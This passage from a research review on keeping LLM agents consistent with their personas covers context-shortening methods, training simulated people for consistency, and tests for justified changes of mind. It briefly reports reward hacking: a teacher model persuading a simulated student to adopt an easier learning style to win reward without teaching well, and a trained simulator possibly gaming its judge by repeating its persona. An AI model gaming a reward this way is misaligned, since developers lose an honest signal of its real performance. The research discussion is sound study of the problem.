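A program can also shorten the transcript. The simplest method is a sliding window, which keeps the most recent messages and drops the rest. The program puts the system prompt back every time, so the persona is kept, but the agent loses what it and the others said earlier. With a window of five rounds, Omar in round eight can't read what Lena said about the budget in round two, and he may well invent a figure.

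*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in agents without personas. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Terra organised up to 20 meetings at once, each with five invitees. After two rounds of replies, it had to propose new times for one of the meetings. The researchers counted how often it proposed a time that somebody had already rejected.

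| What the organiser could read about its 20 meetings | Proposals repeating a rejected time |
|---|---|
| Every reply | About 11% |
| Conversations that the model chose to keep | 58% |
| Whole conversations, the most recently active first | 80% |
| The most recent replies | 97% |

The methods in the last three rows had the same memory limit. Dropping replies by age did so badly because it left fragments of many conversations, with the early rejections missing. Keeping whole conversations avoided this, but the one the agent needed was often gone. Agents that read everything did nearly as well as agents given exactly the right conversation, but used 10.5 times as many tokens. With only two meetings, the choice of method made little difference.

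The information an agent needs to keep depends on its job. Sreedhar and colleagues also tested an agent that received up to 20 invitations and had to avoid promising the same hour twice. Its promises were scattered over many conversations, so keeping a few whole conversations did not help. Even with every earlier reply in its context, the agent offered an already promised hour in 60% to 69% of cases. A short list of promised hours cut this to 28% at 20 invitations. The agent had the information in both conditions, but with the full history it first had to find the promised hours.

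A longer window doesn't necessarily help. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), agents had to develop a shared code over 200 rounds. With windows of 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds, their late-game accuracy was 0.50, 0.34, 0.52 and 0.52. Agents with a window of 10 rounds and a scratchpad for notes reached 0.94. The results come from a single random seed, so small differences mean little, but the gap between agents with and without notes is large.

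These tasks have right answers, and forgetting tends to lower scores on them. In a simulation, a window might also help by removing text that pulls the agent out of role. But compaction did not reliably reset drift in the coding sessions, which is a reason not to count on this benefit.

### Keeping lasting instructions apart

A program can select earlier messages that resemble the current one, rather than the most recent ones. This works well for facts but badly for standing instructions. Suppose a user asks for every answer to begin with the letter R, and nine messages later asks for a description of a pottery kit. The two messages have almost nothing in common, so a search for text about pottery will not find the rule.

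In *Rhea*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) store lasting instructions separately from the rest of the conversation. A small model checks each user message for an instruction that applies to all later replies, and the program puts any such instruction at the top of every later context. The rest of the conversation goes into a second store, where the program keeps the user's words unchanged and also compresses each of the model's replies into eight vectors. When a new message arrives, the program compares vectors to score every past exchange for similarity to the new message. It adds exchanges that score above 0.8 to the context in full, adds those between 0.5 and 0.8 with the reply in compressed form, and leaves out the rest.

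The revised paper, *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), compares this method with other ways of shortening conversations that average more than 60 turns. The tests used Mistral-7B, and GPT-4 scored its answers.

| What the model read | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 6.32 |
| The last five exchanges | 5.03 |
| A running summary | 1.49 |
| The five exchanges that best matched the new message's words | 6.65 |
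| Rhea's selection | 7.36 |

The summary scored so low that this particular way of summarising probably failed altogether. Results were more mixed in Ma and colleagues' interactive stories, where summaries preserved the plot but lost what the player had done.

On a test of following standing rules, the model scored 5.76 when given the whole conversation and 8.18 with Rhea, which combines a separate instruction store with similarity search. Without the instruction store, the score fell to 1.95, so selecting text by similarity alone worked much worse than giving the model the whole conversation. In role-play, ratings for keeping to the persona rose from 4.34 to 5.00 out of 5 in English and from 4.25 to 4.53 in Chinese, but believability barely changed.

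The method can also lose instructions and context. The small model found 34 of 38 lasting instructions in a test set, but also stored 21 messages that weren't. Missing an instruction is worse than storing an extra message, because the rule then disappears. Similarity search can also miss earlier messages that a new one depends on. In one example, a user had the model list a story's characters and locations, then asked it to "list them in the order they appear". The earlier exchange scored too low to be retrieved, and the model left out the locations.

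Rhea only partly leaves the model unchanged. The original parameters stay fixed, but Hong and colleagues train two small add-on modules, which requires an open model. They tested it only on models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. It is also unclear whether Rhea saves time. The two versions of the paper give the same quality scores, but the average time per answer is 29.08 seconds in the original and 9.39 in the revision, compared with 27.29 for reading everything.

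For a simulated town, the instruction store solves only part of the problem. Ruth's persona is already in her system prompt. Every later speaker should respect the £40,000, but it is a fact rather than an instruction, so the small model would probably leave it to the similarity search. A list of established facts, like the list of promised hours, would be a better place for it.

Another approach searches the persona itself. *ID-RAG* (Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues, 2025) stores a character as a network of short facts, such as that Alice is politically conservative. Before each action, a model selects the kinds of facts relevant to the situation, and the program adds the matching ones to the agent's context as sentences. In a simulated mayoral election with five agents, the two candidates had such networks. By the fourth of seven time steps, they recalled their identities better than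 ordinary agents did, with all three models tested.

But a model can recall a persona without acting on it, as the story characters who passed every interview showed. Searching can also miss important parts of the persona. Ruth's bluntness is relevant to everything she says, but a search based on a question about parking might return only her opinion on vans. If a persona is 200 tokens long, it is simpler to repeat all of it.

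### What each remedy costs

The remedies address different failures, so their percentages don't show which works best. Two of the remedies in the table come from earlier experiments. One is the field in which an agent states its role before each message, and the other is checking for faulty lines and regenerating them.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Access needed | Failure it reduced | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
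| Repeating the persona | The persona's length each time | Text only | Fading symptoms | Wears off quickly |
| Short reminder | Two sentences each time | Text only | Fading of strong symptoms | Little help for mild personas |
| Behaviour-specific instruction | Repeated ratings and a monitor | Text only, plus a suitable questionnaire | Fading symptoms | May improve only what the questionnaire covers |
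| "Self" and "partner" labels | Almost none | Control over how the program writes the history | Echoing in pairs, and some drift | Untested in groups |
| Stated role | One sentence per message | A fixed output format | Echoing | Trouble combining it with tools in some models |
| Regenerating faulty lines | Several extra calls per line | Text only, plus a log of past dialogues | Factual errors and inconsistencies | Many errors remain |
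| Sliding window | None; it saves tokens | Text only | None in these trials | Loses early facts and promises |
| List of promises | A short list per message | Text only | Conflicting promises | Omits whatever is not on the list |
| Rhea | A small extra model and two trained modules | An open model | Forgotten instructions | Loses references to earlier messages |

Behaviour-specific instructions require many calls because of the ratings. Four judges each rated seven blocks per conversation, so judging 28 messages took 28 calls before the monitor wrote anything. In a meeting of ten agents, the program would have to rate each agent separately.

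None of the remedies addresses persona collapse. If the model plays Ruth, Omar and Lena as three versions of one moderate person from the first round, correct labels will not make them differ, and a monitor with the first block's ratings as its target will keep them alike. The trials also did not test whether a treated agent can still change its mind for a good reason. A reminder before every message that Ruth opposes the closure might stop her from giving in to the majority, but it might also stop her from accepting Lena's news about the deliveries.

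For the Mill Street meeting, the sensible combination that needs the least extra computation would be to label every line with its speaker's name, mark each agent's own lines as its own, and end each context with the agent's persona and a list of agreed facts. If the persona takes 200 tokens and the list 100, they add 60,000 tokens over the 200 calls of a ten-agent, twenty-round meeting, or about 3% of the two million that the model already reads. There is some evidence for the parts separately, but it comes mostly from pairs of agents and from tasks without personas. A trial of the whole combination would need a comparison meeting with equally long but irrelevant text in the same place, to show whether any improvement came from the content.

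## Training models to stay in role, and how consistent a simulated person should be

Reminders and labels change a model's input but not how it tends to respond. Researchers using an open model can also train it to stay in role, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-8B.

Abdulhai and colleagues were motivated partly by developers' use of simulated people to train AI teachers and therapists. In earlier work, a teacher model could easily persuade a simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, so the teacher could earn its reward without teaching well. Simulated patients were often "cured" after a few turns. Developers normally keep the simulated person fixed while training the teacher or therapist, but Abdulhai and colleagues trained the simulated person and kept its partner fixed.

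### Using consistency as a reward

The simulated person and its partner first produce a dialogue. The judge from the earlier measurements then checks each of the person's lines against the persona, and this prompt-to-line verdict becomes that line's reward.

The program then updates the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes replies more likely if they earned more reward than expected and less likely if they earned less. PPO limits how much each update can change the model, so that one unusual batch of replies does not have too large an effect. The updated model produces new dialogues, and the cycle repeats.

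Before PPO, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the next line of existing dialogues, including lines that do not fit the persona. They also tried replacing PPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO learns from existing lines marked as desirable or undesirable, so the model does not have to generate new dialogues during training.

| Setting | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | PPO | Rise in score with PPO | Fall in inconsistent lines with PPO |
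|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 | 58.5% | 95% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 | 20.6% | 97% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 | 37.6% | 72% |

According to the paper's abstract, the method "reduces inconsistency by over 55%", but this figure probably comes from the 58.5% rise in the consistency score for open conversation. The share of inconsistent lines in open conversation fell by 95%, from 38.1% to 1.9%, so the abstract understates the fall in inconsistency. Its figure is also higher than the average rise in the consistency score, which was 39%.

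In open conversation, supervised fine-tuning did practically as well as PPO. For simulated students and patients, PPO did much better than supervised fine-tuning, and KTO made both less consistent than before training.

The gains from PPO lasted in longer dialogues. At 60 turns, the trained model scored 0.993 in open conversation, 0.990 as a student and 0.877 as a patient, compared with 0.714, 0.829 and 0.571 before training. The trained model's score as a patient fell at every step, from 0.953 at 10 turns to 0.877 at 60, although the paper describes consistency after PPO as stable or improving with length. This means that the share of inconsistent lines rose from 4.7% to 12.3%.

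These results come from 40 new conversations with ten personas from the existing set, so they do not show how well the training would work for an unfamiliar character. The same judge provided both the reward and the final scores. The paper states that human ratings support the gains but gives no separate figures for them, and it does not report the trained model's line-to-line or question-and-answer scores.

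### What a model could learn instead

A model trained this way could learn to get higher scores from the judge without simulating a person better. It could easily do this by restating its persona over and over. In one published dialogue, an agent plays Anaís, a social work student from Chicago who likes to cook. All five of her lines are about food bringing people together, and three mention bridging cultural gaps. The judge passed every line, though few people would talk like this for long.

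*MIMESIS* (2026) presents a method for training simulated customers to behave in assigned ways, such as requesting something that company policy rules out. The method halves the reward if the simulator describes the assigned behaviour instead of showing it.

Training can also reinforce the judge's mistakes. One of Abdulhai and colleagues' simulated students likes to connect ideas from history, art and science. The judge marked three of this student's five lines as contradicting the persona, even though its own explanations described them as fitting this learning style. Another student is supposed to learn from real-world case studies, but makes general remarks about Napoleon and never proposes a case. The judge's explanations describe these remarks more than once as contradicting the persona, but the dialogue received a perfect score. Random mistakes mostly slow training down, but if the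 mistakes favour one kind of reply, the model can learn to produce more of it.

The most serious problem for a simulated meeting is that the judge sees only the persona and a single line. If Ruth answered Lena's news about the deliveries with "Then I'll vote for it", the judge would probably score the line 0, because her persona opposes the closure. If she ignored the news and repeated her objection, the line would score 1. Training on these scores would teach the model playing Ruth to ignore the one fact that should change her mind.

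Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate other qualities of the trained model's conversations. Simulated patients scored 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness, compared with 72% for both in open conversation. However, the ratings covered only ten conversations per setting, and the paper includes none for the untrained model, so the training may not have caused the low scores. On a general test of instruction following, the model did about as well as it had before training.

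Other researchers reward something broader than fit to a persona. Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaArena*, train models on role-play that judges have rated on eight qualities, with adaptability and coherence scored separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a reply if a judge finds it hard to distinguish from what a particular real user would have written. This did better in both human and model evaluations than training the model to match the user's actual reply. The method requires a record of the real person's messages, so it could not be used directly for an invented character.

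### How consistent people are

Training can make a simulated person too consistent if it penalises justified changes of mind, as Abdulhai and colleagues concede their method may. This can distort the behaviour of models trained with the simulation. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) lists "unrealistic persona consistency" among the flaws in simulated users that an assistant can learn to exploit. A model trained to teach a simulated student who never changes might do as badly with real students as one trained with a simulated student who agrees to everything.

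*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people in the same conversations to find out how consistent a simulation should be. Its test, CoCoEval, uses 300 excerpts from real business, academic and government meetings and from debates. A model reads 30 turns, a summary of what came before and a description of the participants, then writes the next 30 turns for everyone. A judge, o4-mini, rates the result from 1 to 10 for consistency and counts instances of ten kinds of behaviour, including contradictions, misunderstandings and interruptions.

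The human conversations scored 5.2 for consistency. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 scored between 8.2 and 9.6, GPT-5.1 scored between 9.2 and 9.8, and Claude Opus 4 scored 9.8. The two GPT models got the lower score in each range when they wrote one turn per request instead of several.

The researchers then listed the ten behaviours in the prompt and told the models to include them as often as the preceding conversation did. GPT-4.1's score fell to 1.3 when it wrote one turn at a time, but stayed at 9.3 when it wrote all 30 turns at once. GPT-5.1 scored 4.6 one turn at a time, close to the human score, but its speakers misunderstood one another unnaturally often. In one academic meeting, a professor has to explain twice in a row that nobody is proposing to change a particular calculation.

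Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 1,450 human conversations brought its score to 5.3, almost exactly the human level. But the average rates of individual behaviours per 30-turn continuation still differed from human rates. GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time in both conditions.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting oneself | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
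| Misunderstanding someone | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Evading a question | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Being unclear about one's intentions | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Giving redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Repeating what was already said | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |

The fine-tuned model matched the human score largely by repeating itself. In one business meeting it simulated, the participants say little more than "Exactly", "That's right" and "Okay". A researcher who looked only at the overall score would have mistaken this for a realistic conversation.

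Kamoi and colleagues count repetition, wordiness and factual errors as inconsistency too, so a score of 5.2 does not mean that people contradict themselves half the time. Contradictions occurred only about once in 176 turns, and about once in 500 and once in 1,500 in the two sets of government meetings, the closest to a town meeting. These rates are rough, because the judge's counts of contradictions hardly correlated with those of human annotators (0.04), and the annotators agreed poorly with one another (0.21). The rates for unclear intentions are probably too high, since the judge found 42 cases in a sample where people found about ten.

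Human inconsistency is therefore a poor excuse for most of the contradictions in simulations. A real person like Ethan, the brewery worker from Wisconsin, might be vague, repeat himself or change his mind about conservation, but he would not forget where he grew up. Near-perfect consistency is a reasonable target for facts like these, but less so for opinions, moods and manners, which can change for good reasons. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that even a lasting human characteristic may appear in only some parts of a conversation.

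### Characters that change coherently

Several projects from 2026 allow for such changes by separating what should stay the same from what may develop. *PERSONA* (2026) includes a test in which characters, such as a food truck owner, go through planned emotional changes, and the model has to keep their core traits while adapting how they express emotion. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) has a judge rate the stability of a character's identity, personality and values separately from its emotional development. A character gets the lowest mark for emotional development if its feelings reverse or disappear without events to justify it.

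*E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) goes further by checking whether changes in a character follow from its experience. Each character has a fixed background, personality, habits and long-term aspiration, but its goals, plans, interests and knowledge can change. A character learns of an event only by observing it or hearing about it. According to Gong and colleagues, *Beyond Static Persona Consistency* (Qi and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates a stable identity from a state that depends on the character's history.

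A judge looks for three errors in the way Gong and colleagues' characters develop. In the Mill Street meeting, an unsupported change would be Ruth accepting the closure for no reason. A missed adaptation would be Ruth still worrying about her flour after Lena's news. Spillover would be Ruth accepting the closure for a good reason but also becoming polite and balanced, though the news gives her no reason to.

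Gong and colleagues simulated ten characters for 60 days with their own system and with four simpler methods. The rate of missed adaptations, where a character fails to change when it should, ranged from 27% to 36%. The rate of spillover, where a character changes in ways unrelated to what happened, ranged from 47% to 56%. These rates may be unreliable, because each method ran only once and the same model generated the characters' lives and judged them.

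Their system had the fewest missed adaptations but not the best overall consistency score. That score can improve when a simulation gets worse, because a character that does very little has few opportunities to be inconsistent. When the researchers continued the simulation for two weeks without letting characters form new goals, the score rose from 53.6 to 58.5. By the second week, characters had no active project 30% of the time, compared with 1% in the full system, and one kept taking breaks.

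### A test for justified change

A judge that reads the whole transcript could recognise that Lena's news answers Ruth's objection. But Gong and colleagues warn that a judge may invent a plausible explanation for whatever a character did. A more reliable test would combine three requirements.

The first is a reason in the transcript. It must appear before the change, Ruth must have been able to read it, and it must come from an event or another speaker. Otherwise an agent could justify any change by making up a reason, such as that the baker next door supports the closure.

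The persona must also allow the change of mind. Ruth's only objection is about her deliveries, so news about them can change her mind. If she opposed any change to the street on principle, the same news should not be enough. The researcher should write down what would persuade each character before running the simulation, because a change of mind is easy to justify afterwards.

Finally, the change must become less common when the reason is missing. The researcher would stop the meeting just before Lena's report, while Ruth still opposes the closure, and make copies that differ only in what Lena says next. In one copy, Lena says the street will close at ten in the morning, after the deliveries. In another, she says it will close at four, before they arrive. In a third, she makes an equally long remark about new benches. Ruth then votes before the others can react and influence her.

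The researcher should also repeat the votes without Ruth's persona. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their story characters to find out which decisions depended on the persona. The table gives invented results for 100 votes in each condition.

| What Lena says | Votes for the closure, with Ruth's persona | Votes for the closure, without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| The street closes at ten | 70 | 92 |
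| The street closes at four | 15 | 90 |
| There will be new benches | 25 | 91 |

Ruth votes for the closure 45 more times after hearing about the ten o'clock closing than after hearing about the benches. Those extra votes are evidence of justified change. Replacing "ten" with "four" removes the effect, so she is responding to what the news means for her deliveries, not just to the fact that Lena spoke. The difference between 25 and 15 could be chance.

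The 25 votes after the remark about benches have no such justification. Some may come from conformity, since Ruth has already read Omar's arguments. Some may also come from the model's default opinion, since without a persona it supports the closure about 90% of the time whatever Lena says. The researcher could separate these causes by repeating the test without Omar's arguments.

The test measures how often the reason matters, but it cannot classify every vote. If Ruth votes for the closure after hearing about the ten o'clock closing, she might have done so anyway, as she did in a quarter of the votes after the remark about benches. The researcher would also have to check her tone, because spillover can occur even when her vote is justified.

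The same test could show whether training for consistency has made an agent too rigid. If Ruth voted against the closure all 300 times, she would get a perfect prompt-to-line score for her votes but would have ignored the answer to her only objection.
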